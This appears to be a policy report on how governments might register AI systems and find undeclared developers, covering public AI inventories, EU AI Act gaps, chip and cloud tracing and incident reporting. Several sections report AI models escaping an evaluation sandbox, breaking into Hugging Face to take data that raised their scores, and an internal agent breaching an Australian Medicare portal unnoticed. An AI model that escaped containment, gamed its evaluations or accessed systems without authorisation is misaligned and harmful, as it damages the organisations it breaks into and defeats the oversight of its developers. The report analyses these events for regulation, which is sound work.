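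The same law delays the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on whether technical standards were ready. According to A&O Shearman, Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An empty database would be legal until December 2027, so there will be no real evidence of how complete it is before 2028.

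### Governments' lists of their own AI

A government should find it much easier to list its own AI than everyone else's. It pays for the systems, employs the people who use them and can order those people to answer questions. The three longest-running efforts to list government AI have all grown quickly.

| Register | What one entry describes | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| US use-case inventories, 11 agencies | One use of AI for a particular purpose | 571 (2023) | 1,110 (2024) |
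| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | One algorithmic tool | 6 (early 2023) | 125 (April 2026) |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | One algorithm, including simple ones | 675 (January 2025) | 1,424 (April 2026) |

The American figures come from *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. The first British count comes from OECD OPSI, which collects examples of innovation in government, and the latest comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*, on the OECD's AI policy site.

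The Netherlands has about a quarter of Britain's population and more than 11 times as many entries, mostly because the Dutch list is broader, so these numbers are a poor basis for ranking the countries. The Dutch list covers municipalities and water boards, and it includes algorithms that few people would call AI. One entry in the Algorithm Register describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to look at first.

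A rising count doesn't prove that a register is becoming more complete either. Suppose the 11 American agencies had 1,000 uses of AI in 2023 and 3,000 in 2024. Their inventories would have nearly doubled while the share of uses they listed fell from 57% to 37%. To know whether that share is rising or falling, somebody has to look for the uses that are missing.

### What American and Dutch auditors found missing

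The law permits some of the gaps in the American inventories. The Department of Defense doesn't have to publish one, as GAO notes, although it is probably among the government's most important users of AI. Other agencies can leave out sensitive uses and some research. In June 2025 the tax authority, the IRS, had 126 active uses on its internal list, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). Of these, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research projects. The public could therefore see at most 61, or 48%, even if the IRS had recorded every use correctly. An AI safety institute could ask for the internal list, which would be a much better source than the public one.

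The Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms and guarantees their loans, published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, although federal law required one every year, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns*. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency had an internal list in 2024 but kept it private, citing poor documentation and staff turnover. That year Senator Joni Ernst asked why the agency had not reported AI that its officials had publicly said they used to detect loan fraud and screen applications for pandemic relief.

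FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory in March 2026, two months late. The inventory has seven entries, and officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that all seven projects were at an early stage. For at least four years before that, a count based on published inventories would have shown the SBA as having no AI.

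The gap appears to be larger in the Netherlands. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) studied a selection of government bodies for its report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. Many already used AI, mostly for internal work such as searching and processing information. Members of the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer, later cited the report as showing that only 5% of high-risk systems were in the Algorithm Register. If that figure is right, the register still lacked most high-risk systems nearly two years after its launch in December 2022.

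The register is better now. In December 2025 it had 1,214 entries from 300 public bodies, according to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. Officials had classed 31 of these as high-risk AI, 572 as "impactful" algorithms and 611 as other algorithms. Another 200 bodies had accounts but no published entries. Some may have nothing to register and others may not have registered their systems yet, but the register doesn't show which.

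Dutch ministries also vary greatly in how many algorithms they register. The finance ministry had 98 entries in June 2025, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister en de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025). The defence ministry had two. Tuinman, the state secretary for defence, called the register valuable but told parliament that operational effectiveness currently mattered more. The totals are therefore not a reliable measure of how many algorithms each ministry uses.

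Some agencies may leave tools off a register because they don't realise the tools belong there. A study of Dutch public bodies looked at software that picks out files for an official to check, such as benefit claims that might be fraudulent. The researchers warned that agencies might not recognise all their risk-selection tools as such, and the interior ministry agreed in its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026). One reason is that officials struggle to distinguish selection in general from selection that profiles people.

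Britain appears to have done better, but against an easier target. The government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools that departments had identified by that March, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that it did. The promise covered ministries but not the public bodies attached to them, though these also have to publish records. And because departments identified the tools themselves, a department could have kept the promise even if it had overlooked half of its tools.

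### What made the lists more complete

Deadlines seem to help when someone monitors progress. Dutch ministries agreed to register all their high-risk systems by the end of 2025, according to the Eerste Kamer (2025), and the register grew by 80% between January and mid-December. The deadline alone doesn't explain this growth, because Parliament had also passed several motions demanding progress, the ministries had to report on it every year, and a public dashboard showed how many entries each had made. It is also unclear whether the ministries met the deadline, because the 31 high-risk systems registered could be nearly all of their high-risk systems or a small fraction.

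A legal duty doesn't seem to be enough by itself. The Small Business Administration ignored its duty for years, while the Dutch register passed 1,000 entries without one. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) records the government's decision not to make registration compulsory for now. The government preferred to develop standards that auditors could check, and to have agencies answer to elected councils and regulators for the results. That may work, but a ministry with other priorities can still do what the defence ministry did.

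Publishing a list lets outsiders spot omissions, as Senator Ernst did by comparing the Small Business Administration's reporting with its officials' own statements, but only if they can find the information. Since February 2025, Australia has required government bodies to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many of these were hard to find or not very informative. No single register collects them, so a researcher has to search agency by agency.

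Someone also needs to be responsible for the entries and have time to work on them. When staff left the Small Business Administration, work on its entries lapsed, and GAO recommended that the agency write down its procedures and define who does what. Keijzer, the Dutch housing minister, aimed to register all her ministry's impactful algorithms by the end of 2026 but warned that the people who could do it were scarce and also had old computer systems to modernise. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that smaller public bodies were more likely to fall behind for the same reason. There is less evidence about financial incentives. None of the three governments seems to have made an agency's funding depend on its entries, though this might work better than sending more reminders.

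The Dutch government has asked its internal audit service to test whether the register is accurate and complete. If the auditors only ask each agency what algorithms it uses, they will miss tools that the agency doesn't recognise as algorithms. Software contracts and payment records would give them a second list that doesn't depend on that judgement, although it would still omit tools written by an agency's own staff.

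## Which AI systems can escape both registration and testing?

Unreleased models and internal agents can escape both registration and testing, even when every regulator knows their developer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers, with an unreleased model doing much of the work, and an internal OpenAI agent broke into the computers of an Australian government agency. The British and American institutes have tested OpenAI's products, but no law clearly required the company to register the unreleased model or the internal agent, or to submit either for testing. Private copies of open-weight models and closed models from uncooperative foreign developers can also escape both requirements.

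### Models that companies use only internally

EU law doesn't clearly cover a model that its developer never releases. The AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to Huxiu, the duties to document a model, test it, secure it and report serious incidents all fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider only when it first supplies a model in the EU. A company that keeps a model to itself may have none of these duties, however capable the model is.

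Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The word "before" supports a narrow exclusion, which would protect a model only on its way to release. So does the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold. Models usually cross it in the middle of training, so the duty would make little sense if the Act exempted every model not yet on sale. But neither argument helps much with a model that the developer never means to sell.

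The Commission's guidance closes part of the gap by treating some internal use as a release. Larkfield's private model would probably count as a release if its engineers used it to run the Heron service, but probably not if they only experimented on it. To find out, officials would have to know that the model existed and then ask Larkfield how it was used.

Some American states go slightly further. According to Huxiu, Illinois's law on AI safety measures lists development among the activities it regulates. State laws can also cover internal models indirectly, by requiring risk assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits. But the main disclosures are still due when a company deploys a model.

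### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was what OpenAI calls a "highly capable, internal-only research model", which was responsible for much of what followed. The company had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do without them.

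OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from its other systems and the internet. The models could reach one internal service, which they used to download approved software. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, broke into other OpenAI systems and reached the internet. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source of material related to the test, broke in, and took information that raised their scores.

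The authorities first heard about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which reported it to local police before it knew whose models were responsible and announced it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were its own. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had told any government before then. The FBI declined to comment on 23 July, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

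There had been warnings inside the company. OpenAI's technical report says that its agents had used the same download service to send each other messages in May, and that in early July the agents compromised the service and caused an outage. An institute that knew about the outage could have asked to see the research model before the break-in. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation run on a separate system that the company doesn't monitor by default, so OpenAI was watching these models less closely than some of its other agents.

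American law didn't require OpenAI to disclose the break-in. Booth explains that the California and New York laws cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, but that it was changed after lobbying from OpenAI and others.

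Europe's position is better but uncertain. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Much could depend on which models are involved. If one is already on the European market, the Commission can identify a provider that has a duty to report. The company can argue that the exclusion applies if a research model acts alone.

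The AI Office's October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic will test these arguments. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, the requests also covered a second incident from the summer, in which a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Nobody outside the companies can count their internal models, but there is some evidence of how much trouble these models have caused. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has searched its records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for similar behaviour. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by early October the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. The search was costing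 more than $500,000 a day and used about 7,000 chips. A smaller developer might not be able to afford such a search, and no government could do it without the company's records.

### Where a register loses sight of an open model

Suppose Larkfield publishes Heron's weights. The Commission already has a notice about Heron, and any institute can now download the model and test it, as CAISI did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But governments will probably never know more about where Heron is and who is using it than they do on the day the weights are published.

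A security consultancy in Lyon then downloads the files. The hosting site adds one to its download count, and nobody has to tell the Commission. If the consultancy gives a partner a copy on a hard drive, that copy won't appear even in the download count.

Next, the consultancy trains Heron on another 100 million tokens, mostly computer code and descriptions of past security flaws. By the rule of thumb, this training takes 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^8, or 9 × 10^19 FLOP, which would take about an hour on 64 chips like Larkfield's. The consultancy would have to use 50,000 times as much compute before it took on a provider's duties.

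Finally, the consultancy runs the new model on its own computers, for its own staff. Researchers might find a published model and guess where it came from, but this one has no public file and no customers they could ask. The work isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses either, so the consultancy has nothing to enter in the database that opens to companies in 2027.

A derivative can still end up on the register if someone uses it for regulated work. If the Lyon company were a recruitment agency that used its version of Heron to rank job applicants, it would have to register the system from December 2027, but its entry wouldn't have to mention Heron.

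The best evidence of this group's size is the number of derivatives people publish, which is more than 150,000 for Alibaba's Qwen models alone. No similar figure exists for modified models that people keep private, and it is hard to see how anyone could produce one.

Testing the original model partly makes up for this. Most derivatives can do roughly what the original can, so testing Heron without its safeguards would give an institute a fair idea of the dangers of a copy whose owner had removed them. But the test would be a poor guide to a copy that someone had trained in a new and dangerous skill. The consultancy's hour of training uses very little compute, but its 100 million tokens, if well chosen, could make Heron much better at breaking into networks.

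### Developers with no local office

For a country like Australia or Britain, nearly every frontier developer is foreign. What it can demand of a developer depends on what the developer would lose by refusing.

| Developer's tie to the country | What the government can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Office or research staff | Question managers, inspect records, impose fines | The company can move its staff elsewhere |
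| Customers but no office | Set conditions for sale, or block sales | The company can withdraw its products |
| Open-weight model that local people download | Test the model and regulate the local companies that use it | Nobody can recall the copies |
| None | Ask the developer or its home government | Either can say no |

OpenAI has a lot to lose in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, flew from the United States to answer questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, and the company has set up an Australian taskforce. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommends that the government work with this taskforce. It also recommends increasing the government's leverage by encouraging frontier companies to do more research, training and safety work in Australia.

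That would give the government more to inspect and more staff to question. But a government that has spent years attracting a laboratory may hesitate to fine it, for much the same reason that British ministers worry about losing early access to models.

A Chinese developer that publishes open weights and earns nothing in Australia has much less to lose. Australia's planned rules will cover frontier companies "operating in Australia", according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A developer in Hangzhou that posts a model on an American website may not count as operating in Australia, even if an Australian hospital runs the model every day.

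The EU's experience suggests that a smaller country would struggle to get documents from such developers. The EU has a far larger market and a law already in force, yet most Chinese providers seem to have ignored the law's requirement to publish a summary of their training data. Those with exempt open-source models don't even need a representative in the EU.

A middle-sized country has more control over local companies, so it could require a cloud company or hospital supplier to say which foreign model it uses, and to stop using the model if testers find a serious flaw. That would produce a decent list of the foreign models in commercial use. The list wouldn't cover people who run a model at home, or criminals who use one to attack the country from abroad.

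Open-weight developers can escape registration more easily than testing, because an institute can download their models without permission. A foreign developer that keeps its weights private and refuses to cooperate can escape both. If it sells only at home, institutes in other countries may learn the model's name from a news report but have no other information they can check.

### The Medicare breach

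An AI agent can also cause harm in a country where nobody has chosen to use it. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

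The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. It didn't get into anyone's medical records, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. Kwon later told the parliamentary hearing that the breach was "not super-sophisticated".

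Nobody in Australia noticed the incident. OpenAI's security team had written it up internally by 12 August, after reviewing old records, but didn't contact Services Australia until 10 September, when it sent an email at 2.42 am to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

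Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September and called it "obviously unacceptable". OpenAI apologised the following week in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), saying its models had accessed several government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The company has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state sites.

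Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Waiting is a normal instinct after a security breach, but it left the flaw open to anyone else who found it. The official review judged the timing and method of disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures for malicious cyberattacks weren't designed to recognise this kind of incident.

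### Whether a register would have helped

A register of models would not have prevented the breach. Australian officials already knew about OpenAI, and registering the model would not have repaired the portal or kept the agent away from it. If OpenAI had to register only the models it released, the agent's model might not have been on the list.

Nor would a register have done much about the delay, which had three parts.

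| Stage | Dates | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Monitoring agents during training and tests |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | A legal deadline for reporting |
| Email to the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 10 to 19 September | 9 | An agreed contact and clear rules on whom to tell |

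A register could have saved at most the last nine of the 92 days. If registering a company had meant exchanging emergency contacts, OpenAI would have had a better address than a public inbox, and the institute might have heard on the first of those nine days.

A reporting deadline would have saved more time. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of recording the incident internally, the limit New York sets for the most serious incidents, the government would have heard by 15 August, at least 26 days earlier than it did. No reporting deadline could have shortened the first 54 days if OpenAI really didn't know what its agent had done.

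A register of agents might be more useful than a register of models, but only when the agent shows its identifier and the victim notices the attack. If every agent carried an identifier that a victim could look up, Hugging Face might have learned within hours whose models had attacked it, instead of waiting for OpenAI's announcement. But an agent that has broken out of a sandbox can't be relied on to show its identifier. Services Australia had nothing to look up because it didn't know that anything had happened. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

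Anthropic told the same hearing that it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. Officials can search their own computers for signs of a break-in, but they can't check Anthropic's records to see how thorough its search was.

### What Australia plans to require

On 10 November Albanese announced a new regulator and legally binding standards for frontier AI companies. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, one of which was to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. Legislation is due in 2027. As White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the plan, companies would have to:

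- add cybersecurity safeguards;
- assess the risks of their models;
- report incidents to the government;
- keep security controls in place during both development and deployment;
- let third parties evaluate their models;
- keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

None of these requires a company to register itself or its models. The plan covers development, so it could reach internal models like the one that entered the Medicare portal, while most of the EU's duties may not reach such models. Security controls could make such a breach less likely, and incident reports would shorten the 29 days that OpenAI spent gathering facts. OpenAI and Anthropic told the hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

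The regulator will still have to work out which companies the law applies to. It could build a basic list from the frameworks that companies disclose, but the list would miss any company that disclosed nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic will be easy to identify, but the regulator will find it much harder to apply the law to a developer with no Australian office whose agents break into a website and leave no obvious trace, because it may never learn that there was an incident to report.

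## How could a government find developers who have not declared themselves?

A government could probably find most very large training runs by combining records that other companies already keep. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 30,000 advanced chips for 100 days, about 40 megawatts of power and more than $100 million, so chip sellers, landlords and power companies would each have some record of it. No government is known to combine these records to look for AI developers. The United States collects some of them, mainly to keep advanced chips out of China. A small project to build a dangerous model could go unnoticed in all of these records, and officials would be more likely to hear about it from an insider or a victim.

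| Evidence | What it shows | Who holds it | What it misses | Government use now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Cloud companies | Developers that own their chips | US rules require checks for Chinese customers abroad |
| Chip sales and exports | Who bought chips, and where the seller sent them | Chipmakers, distributors, export officials | Smuggling, resale and what the chips do | The US uses them to enforce export controls |
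| Permits and power | Where the large data centres are | Planning authorities, power companies | Who uses the building, and why | US guidance tells chip exporters to examine large sites |
| Public traces | Models, papers and test scores | Anyone who looks | Developers that publish nothing | CAISI tests some published Chinese models |
| Incident reports | Harm and security breaches | Developers and victims | Incidents that nobody notices or can trace | The EU, China and some US states require them |
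| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | Employees and contractors | Projects whose staff keep quiet | The EU's AI Office takes reports |

### Estimating training compute from a cloud bill

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, rents 30,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds. Each chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that Larkfield uses 40% of their capacity. The estimate is then:

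training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

That is just above 10^26, the threshold in New York and California. The cloud company knows the number of chips and the rental period from its own bill, and it can look up the chips' top speed, but it has to guess the share of capacity used. At 30%, the total would be 7.8 × 10^25, and at 50% it would be 1.3 × 10^26. The company can therefore tell that Larkfield is close to the threshold, but not which side it is on. The bill also doesn't show that Larkfield trained anything, because Larkfield could have used the same chips to answer customers' questions for the 100 days.

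Larkfield could make the run harder to detect by splitting it among three providers. It could train on 10,000 chips for 100 days at each, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would have a record of about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below 10^26. To find the full run, officials would have to recognise the same customer in all three records, perhaps under the names of different subsidiaries, and add up the totals. But the run would take 300 days, which is a long time when rivals release new models every few months. Larkfield could save time by using all three providers at once, but their data centres would then have to exchange large amounts of data throughout the run.

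Cloud records would be no use for finding Larkfield if it bought its own chips. They are most informative about developers that rent chips, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which governments already know about.

### American rules for cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed rules that would have given it some of these records. The rules would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The companies would also have had to report dealings with foreigners that could lead to the training of a large model useful for malicious cyber activity, as Gibson Dunn explains in *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024). The proposal had not become law by March 2025, and by then President Trump had revoked one of the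 two executive orders behind it. That order had also required owners of large computing clusters to report them, and no general duty to report clusters or training runs has replaced it.

Until last month, American export controls didn't cover renting out computing power either. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, decided in 2009 that they didn't cover cloud computing and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in another country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes one suspected case, involving the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed.

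Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence for advanced chips bound for overseas data centres that will supply a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters and data centres have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

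The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the 40% utilisation used above, a customer just under the limit would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule also counts the combined computing power of data centres that work together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which should make it harder to avoid the limit by splitting a run. But the duty depends on what the exporter or operator knows, and a data centre may not know what its customer has rented elsewhere.

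If a government applied a limit this low to all customers, it would learn about nearly every developer that rented enough chips for a frontier model. But the American rule applies only to customers from a few countries, and even they have another option. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips inside the United States.

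The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in June, would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes these reports as voluntary. They would come from companies that had chosen to look for misuse, so a developer that wanted to hide could rent from one that hadn't.

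### Following the chips

Chip records can reveal developers that own their hardware. Very few companies design the most advanced chips, so a government could start with their sales records. Chips become harder to trace after the first sale. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*).

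BIS looks for diverted chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own admissions and visits to foreign sites. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) recounts a Reuters report that American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments of servers. These methods catch some smugglers, but one estimate that Tavenner cites is that smugglers still got more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were as fast as Larkfield's, they could support 15 runs like the one above at the same time. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from detected cases, and Feldgoise says nobody knows whether 50% or 90% of the smuggling is hidden.

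Congress may soon require chips to support location verification, which would help with the search. A trusted server can send a chip a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If a chip is supposed to be in Singapore but is in Beijing, it can't reply that quickly to a server in Singapore. A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location, because network congestion can also cause a delay.

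The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way to check whether they have been diverted. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 8 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the House's annual defence bill now included the act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

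The committee's version of the bill allows other methods besides the timed signal, including periodic inspections. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company could move chips before an inspector arrived unless visits were random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspection. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

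For an AI safety institute, the bill's bigger weakness is that it applies to chips in foreign countries, so it wouldn't help find an undeclared developer in Texas. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it or what they are training. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests combining location checks with a central register of chips, which could be more useful for finding developers. If the register recorded every owner of more than, say, 5,000 advanced chips, an institute could compare those names with its list of developers and ask about any that weren't on it.

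### Buildings and power

If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, Larkfield's 30,000 chips would draw 42 megawatts. A site of that size needs a large grid connection and usually planning permission, so the local power company and planning authority will know about it months or years before training starts. The only other evidence that might appear this early is a large chip order.

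BIS already treats power as a sign of training capacity. In May 2025 it advised exporters to look more closely at data centres that could run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. By the same arithmetic, 10 megawatts would power about 7,000 chips, which could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* lists other warning signs in the guidance, including a sudden jump in orders, a residential address, and a data centre that lacks the infrastructure to run the chips ordered.

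Power records are much more useful for finding buildings than for finding developers. The name on a planning application may belong to a property company, and the tenant may be a cloud provider with hundreds of customers. A large run can also be a small share of a site's electricity use. In a data centre that draws 500 megawatts, Larkfield's run would account for about 8%, and the power company would have no reason to notice it.

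### What developers publish

Most developers want attention, so an institute can find many of them by reading what they publish. Epoch AI compiled its list of 33 large models this way, without any legal powers. A few analysts could keep a similar list for a government and compare it with a list from another source to estimate how many developers were missing from both. Reading publications works well for finding a Chinese company that releases its model weights but does not reply to EU regulators.

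Searching published work fails for developers that publish nothing. Papers and job advertisements may still show that a company has hired people who know how to train large models, or that its researchers have suddenly stopped publishing. Such clues could justify a polite inquiry, but they would be weak grounds for a formal investigation.

### What incident reports can reveal

Even a secretive developer may attract attention if its models cause harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed narrower requirements.

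In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
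- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper (2025) reports widespread industry complaints that these terms are vague. The EU's code of practice is more specific about timing. For example, it gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

A developer's obligations are less clear when its model misbehaves without causing measurable harm. OpenAI filed a report in September after its agents hijacked a German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody had stolen anything or shown any damage, so no deadline obviously applied.

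The Act's exemption for research and testing leaves another gap. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but MLex reports that it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes a closed test and attacks a real company. Herbosch mentions that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in anyway.

These reports are valuable for supervising known developers, but they are a poor way to find unknown ones. A company that has avoided notifying the Commission about its model is unlikely to file a report that identifies it. A victim's report is more promising because the victim has no reason to protect the developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack on its systems, but only OpenAI's announcement revealed whose agent it was.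 If the agent had belonged to an undeclared developer that kept quiet, the police would have known that somebody had a very capable agent, but perhaps not who.

Reports about products could help with less dramatic cases. The AI Act will also require companies that provide high-risk systems to tell national authorities about serious incidents. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gives August 2026 as the start date, but the EU has since delayed the main high-risk rules to December 2027, so few reports are likely before then. Once reports arrive, officials could ask which model each faulty product was built on, and they may learn of models they did not know about.

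### Whistleblowers and complaints

An employee can report a training run before it has finished and explain what the model is for, which chip records and electricity bills can't show. The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and the Office can reply with questions without learning who the person is. EU law protects people from retaliation by their employers if they report breaches of the AI Act, but that protection may be of little use to an engineer in California or Hangzhou.

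Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model also have the right to complain to the Office if they think the model's provider has broken the rules. A complaint must give the provider's contact details, the facts and the reasons for suspecting a breach. The Office could learn of a new provider this way, but only if that provider already has business customers.

People also need to know that a channel exists. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagined an American company whose new model was dangerously speeding up its own research. Some staff were worried but didn't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. They proposed regular interviews with employees of frontier companies, resident inspectors inside those companies, and hotlines staffed by people who understood AI, but only the hotlines would help with an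 undeclared developer.

Offering rewards might persuade more people to report undeclared developers. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). The House still had to approve it. A similar reward for reporting an undeclared frontier model would be a weak incentive in New York, where the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. A whistleblower who reported a developer that had failed to file for a full year would receive at most about $110,000, probably less than the whistleblower's annual pay.

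### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Cloud customers reasonably expect their provider not to look at their work, but a provider can report a customer's name, number of chips and rental period without doing so. Those facts can still be trade secrets, since a rival that knew Larkfield had rented 30,000 chips would expect a new model. A government could limit the damage by keeping the reports confidential and setting a high threshold for reporting. At $2 an hour for each chip, Larkfield's run would cost $144 million, and very few customers spend that much. The 2024 proposal was harder to defend on privacy grounds because its identity checks applied to foreign customers in general, most of whom would never train a large model.

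Critics of location checks fear that the American government could use them to monitor chip owners around the world. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This answers the privacy objection well but makes the checks much less useful for an inventory, because an institute would learn nothing about a developer using its chips where it had said it would. Foreign buyers may also be unconvinced. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether the world will keep trusting American technology with such controls built in.

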